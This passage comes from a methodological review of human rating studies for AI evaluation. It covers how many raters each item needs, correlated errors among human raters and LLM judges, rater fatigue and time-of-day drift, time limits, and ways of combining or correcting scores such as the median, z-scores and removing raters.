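For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough under at least one scoring method, usually with more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

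However, the best designs for total variation contain very few items. At 120 ratings per comment, 1,000 ratings cover about eight comments, and at 240 ratings per tweet, 250 ratings cover one. Such small tests work in the simulator because it adds noise to B's answers on every item. A real model might fail only on sarcasm or on one dialect, and eight comments could easily include neither. Pandita and colleagues could not afford to collect new ratings to check their predictions.

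The best k also depends on the statistic. At the same budgets, the confidence interval for total variation was narrowest with only one to eight raters per item. A designer who wants to know how much better A is, not just whether it is better, may therefore need more items and smaller panels than the table suggests.

### Numerical scores and smaller differences

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier simulation that used numerical ratings instead of categories. They scored each model by how far its average for an item was from the human average. They also used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far ratings would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. More raters were better by both measures, up to about 100 per item.

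Adding items helped more when Homan and colleagues counted only how often model A was closer than model B to the human average. A small error in an item's average changes each model's distance from it, but seldom changes which model is closer.

With 1,000 items, Homan and colleagues needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total, to detect a difference in average distance. This is far more than the 1,000 ratings in the later simulation, probably because they made the two models more alike, although the noise settings in the two simulators are not directly comparable. Before using either figure, a designer should decide how small a difference the test has to detect.

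### When the same people rate many items

Both simulators draw the ratings of each item independently, as if no one rated more than one item. In practice, a rater who is quick to call things unsafe affects every conversation they judge. Pandita, Korn and colleagues measured this effect in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026) by resampling real ratings along with the identity of each rater.

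All 123 DICES raters had judged all 350 conversations, so the researchers could either draw new raters for each conversation or use one group throughout. They scored each model by the average absolute difference between its share of each answer and the human raters' share. With a budget of 1,000 ratings, using one group raised the best panel size, k, from 40 to 100. Because 100 was the largest panel they tried, the best size may be larger.

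In the toxicity data, the same workers had rated batches of 20 comments. When the researchers kept these batches together, the best k for the same measure rose from 9 to 20 and the budget from 500 ratings to 1,000. For accuracy, the best k stayed at 1, but the budget rose from 500 to 2,500. Studies that treat repeat raters as new people can therefore badly underestimate how many ratings they need.

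The DICES results also weaken the case for using one rater per item to measure accuracy. The best k for accuracy was 40, with a budget of 5,000 ratings, whereas the 2025 simulation found a best k of 1, with a budget of 1,000. When Pandita and colleagues reduced the noise in model B from 30% to 20% and used one group of raters throughout, they could not separate the models by accuracy even with 50,000 ratings.

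### Why a translation study favoured one rating

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems, including a human reference translation in each set. Three translators judged every translation. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings.

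They measured how often one study's findings would hold up in another. A pair of studies counted as stable if every significant difference between systems in the first pointed the same way in the second. For both languages, one rating on each of n documents consistently gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

The studies reach different conclusions mainly because they estimate different things. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average quality over all documents. For that average, rating a new document adds as much information about the raters' general opinion as a second rating of a document already rated, and it also reduces the error from the choice of documents. The generalizability formula gives the same result when each prompt has new raters. Total variation, by contrast, compares a model with the spread of opinion on each item, which can't be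 estimated from a single rating.

The Chinese translations show that an average can be reliable even when the individual judgements are noisy. Two translators' rankings of the systems had an average correlation of only 0.29 on a single document, but the correlation was 0.85 over all the documents they had both rated.

The studies also make different assumptions. Riley and colleagues used trained professionals and real systems, whose quality varied from document to document. Pandita and colleagues simulated crowd opinions on contentious questions, using a model whose answers were noisy on every item. Riley and colleagues had only three ratings per translation and compared one rating with two, so their results don't show how a panel of ten or more would perform. They also caution that their advice may not apply to raters without expertise.

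On other points the studies are compatible. The 2025 simulation also favoured one or two ratings per item for accuracy on most datasets.

Rater assignment can matter as much as the number of raters. Having the same translator judge every system's version of a document roughly doubled the stability of the German rankings, compared with assigning translations without restriction. A harsh translator then lowers all the systems' scores together. This improvement requires no extra ratings.

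### Raters who make the same mistakes

Adding raters reduces error only if their errors are at least partly independent. If every pair of raters' errors has a correlation of r, the error variance of the panel's average is (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k times that of one rater. The panel is then worth only this many independent raters:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a correlation of r = 0.1, ten raters count as 5.3 independent raters and a hundred count as 9.2. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is 10 here, however many raters the designer adds.

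This formula looks like Spearman-Brown, but here r is the correlation between errors. In Spearman-Brown, r is the correlation between ratings, which should come from real differences between the items. A pilot cannot separate the two correlations without some outside standard. If all the raters favour longer answers, for example, Spearman-Brown correctly predicts that a larger panel will be more reliable, but its ratings will partly measure length.

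Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about LLM judges, which may agree because they share a bias. Changing the test can expose some biases. If a judge favours whichever answer comes first, swapping the order will change its verdict.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine LLM judges from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided how one sentence related to another, for example whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise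 this number above about 2.6.

The results were similar on two other sets of sentences and on a set of preferences between chatbot answers.

| Task | Effective judges | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Preferences between answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

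Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy on the first set. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent ones, so the last four added very little. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. The one exception was an unstable method that did better on one task but worse than a simple majority vote on another.

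Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Some of the shared error reflects disagreement among people. If 55 people choose one label and 45 another, nine judges that side with the 45 all count as wrong. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. This comparison is rough because the human estimate draws labels from a pool without tracking who gave them, so it misses habits a person carries from one item to the next. The judges are models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models' errors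 may be more or less correlated.

Human raters can also make correlated errors, for instance if they come from one narrow group, see each other's scores or consult the same language model. In these cases, recruiting different people or having them work separately is likely to help more than adding similar raters.

### A panel size for each purpose

| Purpose | Suggested design |
|---|---|
| A reliable average for each item | Use the pilot's ICC in the Spearman-Brown formula. With a single-rater reliability of 0.45, five raters reach 0.8 and twelve reach 0.9. |
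| Ranking systems by average quality | Collect one rating per item on as many items as possible, from many raters, and have the same person judge all the systems on an item. If only a few raters are available, use G to choose how many should judge each item. |
| Comparing models by majority-vote accuracy | Start with one to three raters per item and spend the rest of the budget on items. Check the plan by resampling a pilot that records who gave each rating, since contentious questions may need far more. |
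| Comparing models by how well they match the range of opinion | Use more than ten raters per item, and 40 to 100 for contentious questions. Include enough items to cover every type of content that matters. |
| Finding divisive items | Use about 30 raters, which gives a 95% chance of including at least one person from a 10% minority. Have raters with unusual scores repeat the item, to rule out slips. |
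| Scoring with LLM judges | Measure how their errors correlate against human labels, and compare the panel with its best single judge. Beyond about five judges, spend the money on human ratings instead. |

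## Fatigue, session length and time limits

The panel-size formulas don't include the time at which people give their ratings. The way people rate changes over an hour, a day and a project, often in the same direction, and a larger panel does not average out shared changes. Good scheduling can keep these changes from favouring one item or system over another. The effect of time limits is less clear, because the main experiments on them used tasks with checkable answers rather than subjective ratings.

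### Drift within a session

Much of the evidence on drift comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) analysed several hundred thousand ratings of web pages. Judges rated each page's overall quality on five points from "bad" to "perfect". These ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 100, so one step on the original scale is 25 points. Microsoft had trained and tested the judges, audited their work and paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush.

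Thomas and colleagues defined a session as a run of ratings with no break longer than an hour. As a session went on, scores rose by an average of 1.09 points per hour and varied less from page to page, and judges spent less time on each rating. The pages came in random order, so later pages should have been no better than earlier ones. The researchers think mental fatigue is the most likely cause, since a tired judge may assume that a page is adequate instead of checking. They add that the rating form may have made good scores easier to click.

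*Effects of Test Duration in Subjective Listening Tests* describes a similar drift in ratings of sound quality. Listeners' ratings of artificially generated environmental sounds rose slightly towards the end of a long test. A second test, with recordings of wind noise inside cars, had similar results. The researchers suggest that listeners get used to the flaws in the recordings. If so, rest breaks may not help much, because listeners may still not notice the flaws after a break.

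The Bing judges also gave higher scores as they became familiar with a website. Each additional page from the same site scored about 0.5 points higher, so the fifth page scored about two points above the first. Raters who read many answers from one chatbot might come to like its style in the same way, although the Bing data cannot confirm this.

### Time of day and day of the week

Time of day had a larger effect than session length. Bing's judges gave their lowest scores between 2 and 6 a.m. and higher ones later in the morning and in the early afternoon. The statistical model allowed for differences between judges, so the pattern isn't just because harsher judges work at night. Scores also tended to be higher early in the week, but this varied by country. Judges in the United States gave higher scores at weekends, and judges in Spain gave very low scores on Mondays.

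| Source of the difference | Points out of 100 | Steps on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hour of the day, lowest to highest | 6.5 | 0.26 |
| Day of the week, lowest to highest | 2.2 | 0.09 |
| One more hour in a session | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| One more page from the same website | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Harsher and more lenient judges (first to third quartile) | 13 to 15 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Two versions of the search engine | At most a few | At most about 0.1 or 0.2 |

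The timing effects are too small to matter much for a single score, but they can distort comparisons between systems whose scores are close. If raters scored all of one chatbot's answers in the first hour of a session and all of another's in the fourth, drift at Bing's rate would give the second chatbot an advantage of about 3.3 points, which is as large as many real differences between versions of Bing. This can happen by accident, for example when a team rates a new system and compares the results with old ratings of its existing one.

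The differences between judges are larger still, but they do less harm if every judge rates all the systems. Analysts can also correct for each judge's severity afterwards if they know who gave each rating.

Temporary changes in raters' lives can also affect scores. In April 2021, a Bing quality measure that normally moved by about 0.1 points a day fell by almost 1.5 points. The fall came mainly from judges in a few countries, and it disappeared when Microsoft collected new labels. A major religious festival had begun when the scores dropped. Thomas and colleagues suspect that some judges were tired or hungry, but they could not confirm it.

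The effects of session length and hour of day are hard to separate. Scores rose as judges worked longer during the day but fell as they worked longer overnight, and fatigue alone would not obviously cause both. Thomas and colleagues estimated the main effects in separate models, so part of the average rise per hour worked could come from judges who start early and continue into hours when scores are higher.

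### The first rating and the order of items

An early rating can influence later ones, an effect called anchoring. When a Bing judge's first label in a session was "bad", later labels were 9% more likely than usual to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". When the first label was "perfect", later ones were 47% more likely to be "perfect".

These percentages probably overstate anchoring, because a lenient judge is more likely both to start with a "perfect" and to give more of them later. The second label in a session was the most likely to match the first, the third was less likely, and the match rate levelled off some time after the tenth. This decline is better evidence of anchoring, because a judge's general severity would raise the match rate throughout the session.

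Anchoring can push later ratings away from earlier ones as well as pull them closer. Thomas and colleagues describe an experiment by Scholer and colleagues in which people first judged 20 documents of high, medium or low quality. Those who had started with good documents then scored the next 28 about 0.3 points lower, on a four-point scale, than those who had started with poor ones. A long run of good items may raise a rater's standards, while a single rating may serve as a starting point for the next. In either case, raters who start with different items may use the scale differently for a while.

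In side-by-side comparisons, the order of the items also affects which one people prefer. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained people the same page of search results on a white background and on a bright green one that made the text hard to read. The green page was preferred by 32% of people when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. Among experienced judges comparing about 5,000 ordinary pairs, being on the left raised a page's share of preferences by only about 2%, though that could still decide a test between two very similar systems.

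### Whether quality falls over months

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, found almost no long-term decline in the quality of crowd workers' work. They studied about nine million contributions to a collection of annotated images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other people's questions and answers. The researchers followed everyone who completed at least 100 batches of a task, which amounted to five hours of work or more.

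Average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions, but rose from 88.1% to 89.0% for checks. The time workers took to check an item fell by about 25%, from 4.5 to 3.4 seconds. Their writing became slightly more repetitive, and a few workers ended up using phrases that would fit almost any image. Hata and colleagues classed 7% of description writers and 2% of question writers as doing this kind of minimal work.

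In a separate experiment, Hata and colleagues told some of 1,134 workers how accurate they had to be for their work to be accepted. Accuracy hardly differed between workers given a 70% threshold and those given a 96% threshold. Workers who fell below the higher threshold tended to leave instead of improving. A worker's accuracy on the first five batches predicted their accuracy near the end to within 3.4 percentage points on average.

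These results are compatible with the Bing study. Hata and colleagues measured each worker's progress over weeks or months, so someone who tired every evening and recovered overnight would look stable. Workers could also stop at any time, and those who found the task exhausting probably left before completing 100 batches. A drift of a twentieth of a step on a quality scale would also rarely turn a correct answer about an image into a wrong one.

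Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, looked for fatigue in a writing task. Software recorded the time and keystrokes of 73 workers as they wrote multiple-choice questions about short passages. Signs of low effort, such as working quickly or copying from the passage, were not significantly related to how many questions a worker had already written. However, the researchers asked workers to stop after eight batches of four questions, which may have been too few for fatigue to show.

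### Falling agreement in the Setswana study

Drift in the average score and loss of agreement are separate problems. If four raters all become more generous by the same amount, their scores rise but they agree as well as before. If they drift in different directions, agreement falls even if the average stays the same.

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) recorded a large fall in agreement. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of 500 tweets over about ten weeks. The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, or 0.2 for these five labels.

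Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, so the share of annotator pairs that agreed on a tweet fell from about 94% to 68%. The largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. The decline is not visible in the kappa for the whole dataset, which was 0.76 and would count as "excellent" on a common scale.

Abdulmumin and colleagues measured runs of identical labels to check whether annotators were labeling automatically. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was consistent for two of the three annotators.

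Run length also depends on how common each label is. If labels come in random order, the average run is about

1 / (1 − Σ p²)

where p is the share of each label. The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an expected run of 1.6. With 5%, 40% and 55%, it would be 1.9. A batch with fewer positive tweets could therefore produce the longer runs even if everyone was paying attention. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest an alert when the average run exceeds 1.8, but a better threshold would depend on each rater's own mix of labels in that batch.

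Speed did not predict agreement. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But annotators sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and they had stopped getting faster before agreement dropped sharply in the fifth. They also spent about the same time on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

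### Does labelling at the same time explain agreement?

Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that the best predictor of agreement is how close together in time the three annotators labelled a tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

They suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy levels and read unclear cases similarly. The data don't establish this, partly because the gaps between labels grew over the project. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh, so anything else that changed between early and late batches could produce the same pattern. The fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the seventh ran into the end of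 the semester. Busy students may have spread their work over more days and paid less attention to it. A fairer test would compare short and long gaps within the same batch, which the published timestamps should allow.

In the table, agreement drops from 0.98 to 0.80 once the gap exceeds a minute, then stays the same for gaps of up to a day. This is also odd, because if mood or energy were the cause, agreement should fall gradually over several hours.

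It is hard to see how three people working separately could label each of 901 tweets within a minute of each other. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, they would have had to stay within about three to seven tweets of each other throughout. If each person's time per tweet had a standard deviation of 15 seconds, two people who started together would typically be a minute apart after eight tweets.

The annotators may therefore have worked side by side. The software hid their labels from one another but could not stop them from talking. A kappa of 0.98 means that about 98% of pairs matched, surprisingly high for a task where the line between negative and neutral was often unclear. Nothing in the study shows that the students discussed their answers, but if they did, their labels were not independent, and the kappa does not measure how well three separate readers agree.

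Without these 901 tweets, kappa for the dataset falls from 0.76 to 0.68. The closely timed labels were probably concentrated in the early batches, so much of the apparent decline may come from inflated agreement at the start. With only three annotators, a change in one person's habits could explain much of the rest.

Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that all annotators finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours. This is inexpensive and probably harmless. They also suggest live sessions in which everyone labels the same tweets at once. This is risky for ratings of taste because raters could influence each other, which would raise agreement. Giving each rater the items in a different random order makes copying harder and still keeps the work within the same window.

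### Time limits when answers can be checked

*Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) found that limiting viewing time can improve judgements. Crowd workers in the United States and India judged whether news articles were relevant to a search topic, on a four-level scale. The researchers compared the majority answer with reference labels from an earlier study. They report the best results when workers had 25 to 30 seconds per article.

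In the first of four experiments in Maddalena's thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, workers could take as long as they liked. Half of their judgements took about 13 seconds or less, and a quarter took less than about 7 seconds. Agreement with the reference labels, measured by kappa, was 0.50 for American workers and 0.47 for Indian workers.

The second experiment used time limits of 3, 7, 15 and 30 seconds. The article disappeared when time ran out, but workers could still answer. For American workers, kappa was 0.39 at 3 seconds, about 0.51 at both 7 and 15, and 0.43 at 30. However, the 30-second articles always came first, when workers were still learning the task.

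The third experiment used the same articles as the first, with a limit of 15 or 30 seconds throughout. Workers could move on early. Kappa ranged from 0.47 to 0.50, almost the same as without a limit.

In the fourth experiment, workers had to look at each article for a fixed time and could not move on early. Maddalena kept the total viewing time per article at about 150 seconds, so shorter views allowed more judgements of each article.

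| Viewing time (seconds) | Judgements per article | Kappa, United States | Kappa, India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 7.9 | 19 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 13.7 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 16.7 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 21.5 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 37.5 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The best values are at 25 and 30 seconds, but the results vary irregularly, as might be expected with only 40 articles on five topics. The gain over untimed work may come from the minimum time rather than the maximum. A maximum time alone hardly changed quality, whereas a compulsory 30 seconds raised kappa to 0.61 in the United States and 0.50 in India. Many untimed workers had answered in a few seconds, which the fixed viewing time prevented.

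Later work found that fairly short time limits do not necessarily reduce quality much. In *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), 60 participants judged the relevance of full documents or short summaries with limits of 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The 15-second limit made them faster without a significant loss of quality. Participants found summaries with a 60-second limit easiest to judge, and good summaries saved as much time as the 15-second limit did.

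Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, tested much shorter limits. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, identified the breed of dog in 250 photographs, which disappeared after 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds depending on the group. Average accuracy was 88.3% at 0.1 seconds, 97.8% at 1 second and 96.0% at 2.5 seconds, after the researchers merged two breeds that participants found hard to tell apart. The groups were so small that the slight drop at 2.5 seconds could easily be chance.

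Lim and colleagues also combined the answers of three participants at a time and kept only the photographs with a clear consensus. Accuracy on those photographs was above 99% even at 0.1 seconds, but only 161 of the 250 remained. Dropping the rest makes sense if they have a correct answer that more time would reveal. In a study of taste, the same filter would remove the items people disagree about.

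The study provides little evidence about which time limits workers prefer. Lim and colleagues infer from a mood questionnaire that people prefer shorter limits, but the reported test statistic is far larger than 30 independent participants could produce. In written comments, six of the ten people given 0.1 seconds found the limit too short, and four of the ten given 2.5 seconds found it too long. Letting people answer early would solve the problem of limits that are too long.

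A slow answer is not necessarily a careful one. Lim and colleagues reanalysed an earlier image-labelling study that had no time limits and found that 95% of participants spent longer on the images they got wrong than on those they got right. The images that took longer were probably more difficult.

### Time limits and matters of taste

None of these experiments shows how a time limit affects ratings of helpfulness, beauty or naturalness. Relevance judgments are the most similar to these ratings, since two earlier sets of official labels for the same news articles agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.55 to 0.77, depending on how the researchers matched the scales). But workers applied a stated definition of relevance, and the researchers could compare their answers with a reference.

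When ratings depend on taste, agreement between raters is a poor substitute for a reference standard, because people with 30 seconds to rate two long answers may all judge by length, layout or a confident tone. A time limit could also change whose preferences the label reflects, because slow readers would see less of each answer.

A designer could test the effect of time limits in a pilot by randomly assigning raters to different limits, including none. The designer could then compare the items' average scores, whether scores track item length more closely under shorter limits, and how often raters give the same score when they rate an item again later. If average scores change under a short limit, the limit has affected what the ratings measure, even if agreement between raters improves.

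Whether a quick reaction is valid depends on the purpose of the ratings. A first impression may be the right measure for an advertising image that people see for a second. It is less suitable for medical advice, where a helpful answer has to be correct.

### Timers for people who rate chatbots

People who train chatbots report time limits that vary widely and sometimes tighten. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that one rater of Google's Gemini models had 30 minutes per task at first, but 15 after about six months (the article is reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025). In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. Raters for the same company told the newspaper they worried about the product's safety.

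In 2025, a writer for The Spinoff described a job with a timer on every task, which at first allowed up to three hours for tasks with several rounds of conversation. The job included finding images and writing prompts and model answers, so the limit is not comparable with one for rating alone. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, recalls that image-matching tasks and reviews of AI output went to someone else when time ran out. The company also calculated performance from the time spent. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists time pressure among workers' complaints about their lack of control over the job.

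Earlier limits were sometimes much shorter. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a Bloomberg report that raters of Google's Bard chatbot sometimes had only three minutes per answer. According to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, limits ranged from 60 seconds to several minutes, and some raters guessed which of two answers was better because they had no time to check. Fortune (2023) reported that Google's guidelines for judging helpfulness included the instruction "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". Labels made this way record how helpful an answer seems, which may differ from how helpful it would be to someone who relied on it.

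These accounts come from small numbers of workers, and none measures how a timer affects ratings. They describe conditions quite different from those in the experiments. Maddalena's workers could still answer after the article disappeared, but Salomons lost the task. If long or difficult items expire more often, they will get fewer ratings, or ratings only from the fastest readers. Lim and colleagues warn that such timeouts also leave workers unpaid for work they have already done.

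### Scheduling the sessions

Thomas and colleagues suggest capping how much one person rates in a session or a day, but none of these studies compared different caps. At Bing's rate of drift, scores would rise by about one point out of 100 in a one-hour session and by more than four in a four-hour one. An hour followed by a break is a reasonable starting point for short items. Long chatbot answers may need shorter sessions. The designer can check this in the pilot by comparing ratings from early and late in a session.

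Each session can begin with a few practice items, ranging from poor to excellent, so that raters can settle into the scale before their ratings count. In Maddalena's untimed experiment, American workers' first two judgements had kappas of 0.41 and 0.36 with the reference labels, compared with an average of 0.50. The anchoring effect at Bing lasted about ten ratings, but ten practice items would be too expensive if each takes several minutes.

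Each rater should see the items in a different random order. If everyone sees the same order, drift gives the last items a higher average, and adding raters will not correct this. With separate random orders, each item comes early for some raters and late for others, so drift becomes noise that averaging can reduce. In paired comparisons, each system should appear equally often on the left and right.

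Randomizing the order of items across a whole project is not enough if the systems' outputs arrive at different times. The safest plan is to release all systems' outputs together and have each rater judge them in the same session. When a new system has to be compared with an old one, the designer should mix some of the old outputs into the new batch and have raters judge them again.

Such repeats can reveal only fairly large shifts unless there are many of them. Suppose a rater's two scores for the same item differ with a standard deviation of one point on a five-point scale. The average change over 100 repeats then has a standard error of 0.1 points. That is enough to detect a shift of 0.26, the full range of Bing's time-of-day effect, but detecting one hour's drift of 0.04 would take more than 2,000 repeats. Small drifts are easier to detect using all the ratings. If the order is random,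 early and late items should be equally good on average, so the designer can look for drift by plotting the average score against position in the session.

Finding such patterns requires a log of who rated each item, when the item appeared, when the rating arrived, and where the item fell in the session. The log should also include expired tasks. Agreement should be calculated for each batch as well as for the whole project.

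| Signal in the log | Possible causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores rise through a session | Fatigue, or getting used to flaws | Shorten sessions and check that systems are balanced within them |
| A rater's scores become less varied | Falling back on a safe score, or a run of similar items | Compare with other raters' scores for the same items |
| Runs are longer than the rater's mix of labels predicts | Autopilot, or items that are not in random order | Check the order, then repeat some of the items |
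| Ratings become faster | Practice, or less reading | Act only if repeats or gold questions also get worse |
| Several raters keep submitting the same item within seconds of each other | Working together or copying | Recompute agreement without those items and give raters different orders |
| Agreement falls from one batch to the next | Drift, busy raters or harder items | Have raters repeat items from an early batch |
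| Long items expire more often | Time limit too short | Extend the limit and collect the missing ratings |
| A rater switches between many tasks in a day | Boredom, lack of work or trouble with one task | Check accuracy before limiting anything |

Switching between types of task is a weak signal. At Bing, each additional type of task in a day was associated with a drop of only 0.3% in agreement with gold labels, and Thomas and colleagues could not tell whether switching caused the drop.

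Signs of low effort are more informative when averaged over a rater's work than for single items. Malaviya and colleagues found that these signs were much more closely related to flaws in the questions when averaged for each worker. Even then, they are a reason to check a rater's work, not to reject it. Keeping the suspect ratings and their timestamps in the data lets an analyst compare the results with and without those ratings.

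## Combining ratings into one label

Aggregation turns several ratings of an item into one label. The simplest methods treat all raters alike. Others first estimate how harsh, erratic or accurate each rater is, which requires stronger assumptions about why raters disagree. Answers C and D in the worked dataset can get the same label or very different ones, depending on the method.

### Majority vote, median and mean

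Majority vote picks the most common rating. It treats ratings as categories with no order, so it works for labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" but suits a five-point scale badly. Answer C gets a 3, but answer D has a tie between 1 and 5, and breaking the tie with a coin toss would make D one of the best answers or one of the worst.

The median is the middle rating, and it requires only that the points on the scale have an order. With four raters, it is the midpoint of the two middle ratings, which is 3 for both C and D. The median protects against a single mistaken rating. If rater 4 had given C a 1 by mistake, C's mean would have fallen to 2.5, but its median would still be 3. When raters are split, however, one more rating can move the median much more than the mean. A fifth rater who gave D a 1 would lower its median from 3 to 1 but its mean only to 2.6, and one who gave it a 5 would raise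 its median to 5 but its mean only to 3.4.

The mean treats all steps on the scale as equal in size. It is 3.0 for both C and D, but the standard deviation is 0 for C and 2.31 for D, so the designer should report the spread beside the mean.

A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average and shrinks as raters are added, so it can't replace the standard deviation. The International Telecommunication Union's standard *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023) requires laboratories to report a 95% interval with every mean score. Its formula gives D an interval from 0.7 to 5.3, which extends past both ends of the scale, and gives C an interval of zero width.

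Standard deviations are easiest to compare between items with similar means. Hoßfeld, Seufert and Naderi point out in *On Inter-Rater Reliability for Crowdsourced QoE* that ratings have less room to vary near the ends of a scale. Four ratings with a mean of 4.5, like A's, can't have a standard deviation above 1.

A low percentile is more useful than the mean when a product has to satisfy most people. In *ZREC*, Zhu, Ak and colleagues calculate the 25th percentile for video tests meant to find a quality level acceptable to 75% of viewers. The 25th percentile is 3 for C and 1 for D.

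### Correcting for severity

Differences in severity can distort comparisons when each item has different raters. The simplest correction subtracts each rater's own average from their ratings.

This correction can distort scores when raters saw different items. Li and Bampis (2016) show in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* that it removes the average quality of the items a person rated along with that person's bias. Suppose rater 1 had rated only A, B and C, and rater 2 only C, E and F. Their averages would be 4 and 2.33. Both gave C a 3, but after the subtraction C would score −1 from rater 1 and +0.67 from rater 2. Rater 2's score for C would be close to rater 1's score for A, which would be +1.

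Random assignment reduces the problem. Answer quality in the worked dataset has a standard deviation of about one point, so the average quality of ten random answers would typically differ from the dataset's average by about 0.3 points, and the average of 100 by about 0.1.

Z-scoring also divides the result by the rater's standard deviation. This assumes that a rater with widely spread scores simply uses more of the scale. In the worked dataset, the average z-score is −0.06 for C and 0.28 for D, so D moves ahead of C. Raters 2 and 4, who liked D, used a narrower range than the others, so their 5s count for more. The labels are also harder to interpret because they are no longer on the original scale.

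A safer correction measures a rater's bias as the average difference between their scores and the panel's averages, using only the items that rater judged. In the example with different items, neither rater would have any bias, because they agree on C.

With the full table, the biases are −0.33 for raters 1 and 3 and +0.33 for raters 2 and 4. Subtracting them changes C's ratings to 3.33, 2.67, 3.33 and 2.67, and D's to 1.33, 4.67, 1.33 and 4.67. Both means are still 3.0, but C's standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.38 and D's falls from 2.31 to 1.92. The correction introduces disagreement about C because it treats a difference of opinion about D as a general difference in severity.

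When every rater rates every item, correcting for rater bias doesn't change any item's mean, because the biases cancel out. The correction matters more when raters saw different items, but a single pass may not be enough. If only harsh raters saw an item, its average is too low and those raters don't appear harsh on it. Repeating the calculation with the corrected averages can fix this if the raters' items overlap. If two groups of raters have no items in common, no calculation can determine whether one group is harsher or rated worse items.

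This kind of correction cannot remove a bias that all raters share. Hoßfeld and colleagues cite crowdsourced studies in which workers scored items too high, typically by 0.25 to 0.75 points, for example because they wanted to please the employer. Finding such a bias requires raters from another source.

### Discarding or down-weighting inconsistent raters

Speech and video engineers also remove raters whose scores look unreliable. Under one rule in the ITU standard, they correlate each rater's scores with the panel's averages and drop raters whose correlation falls below a cut-off. For ratings of single items, the cut-off is 0.7 or one standard deviation below the average correlation, whichever is lower.

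In the worked dataset, the cut-off is about 0.57 and rater 4's correlation is 0.51, so the rule drops rater 4. C stays at 3.0, but D falls to 2.33. Rater 4's correlation would have been 0.83 without D, so the rule removed this rater mainly for holding one of two equally common opinions about one answer.

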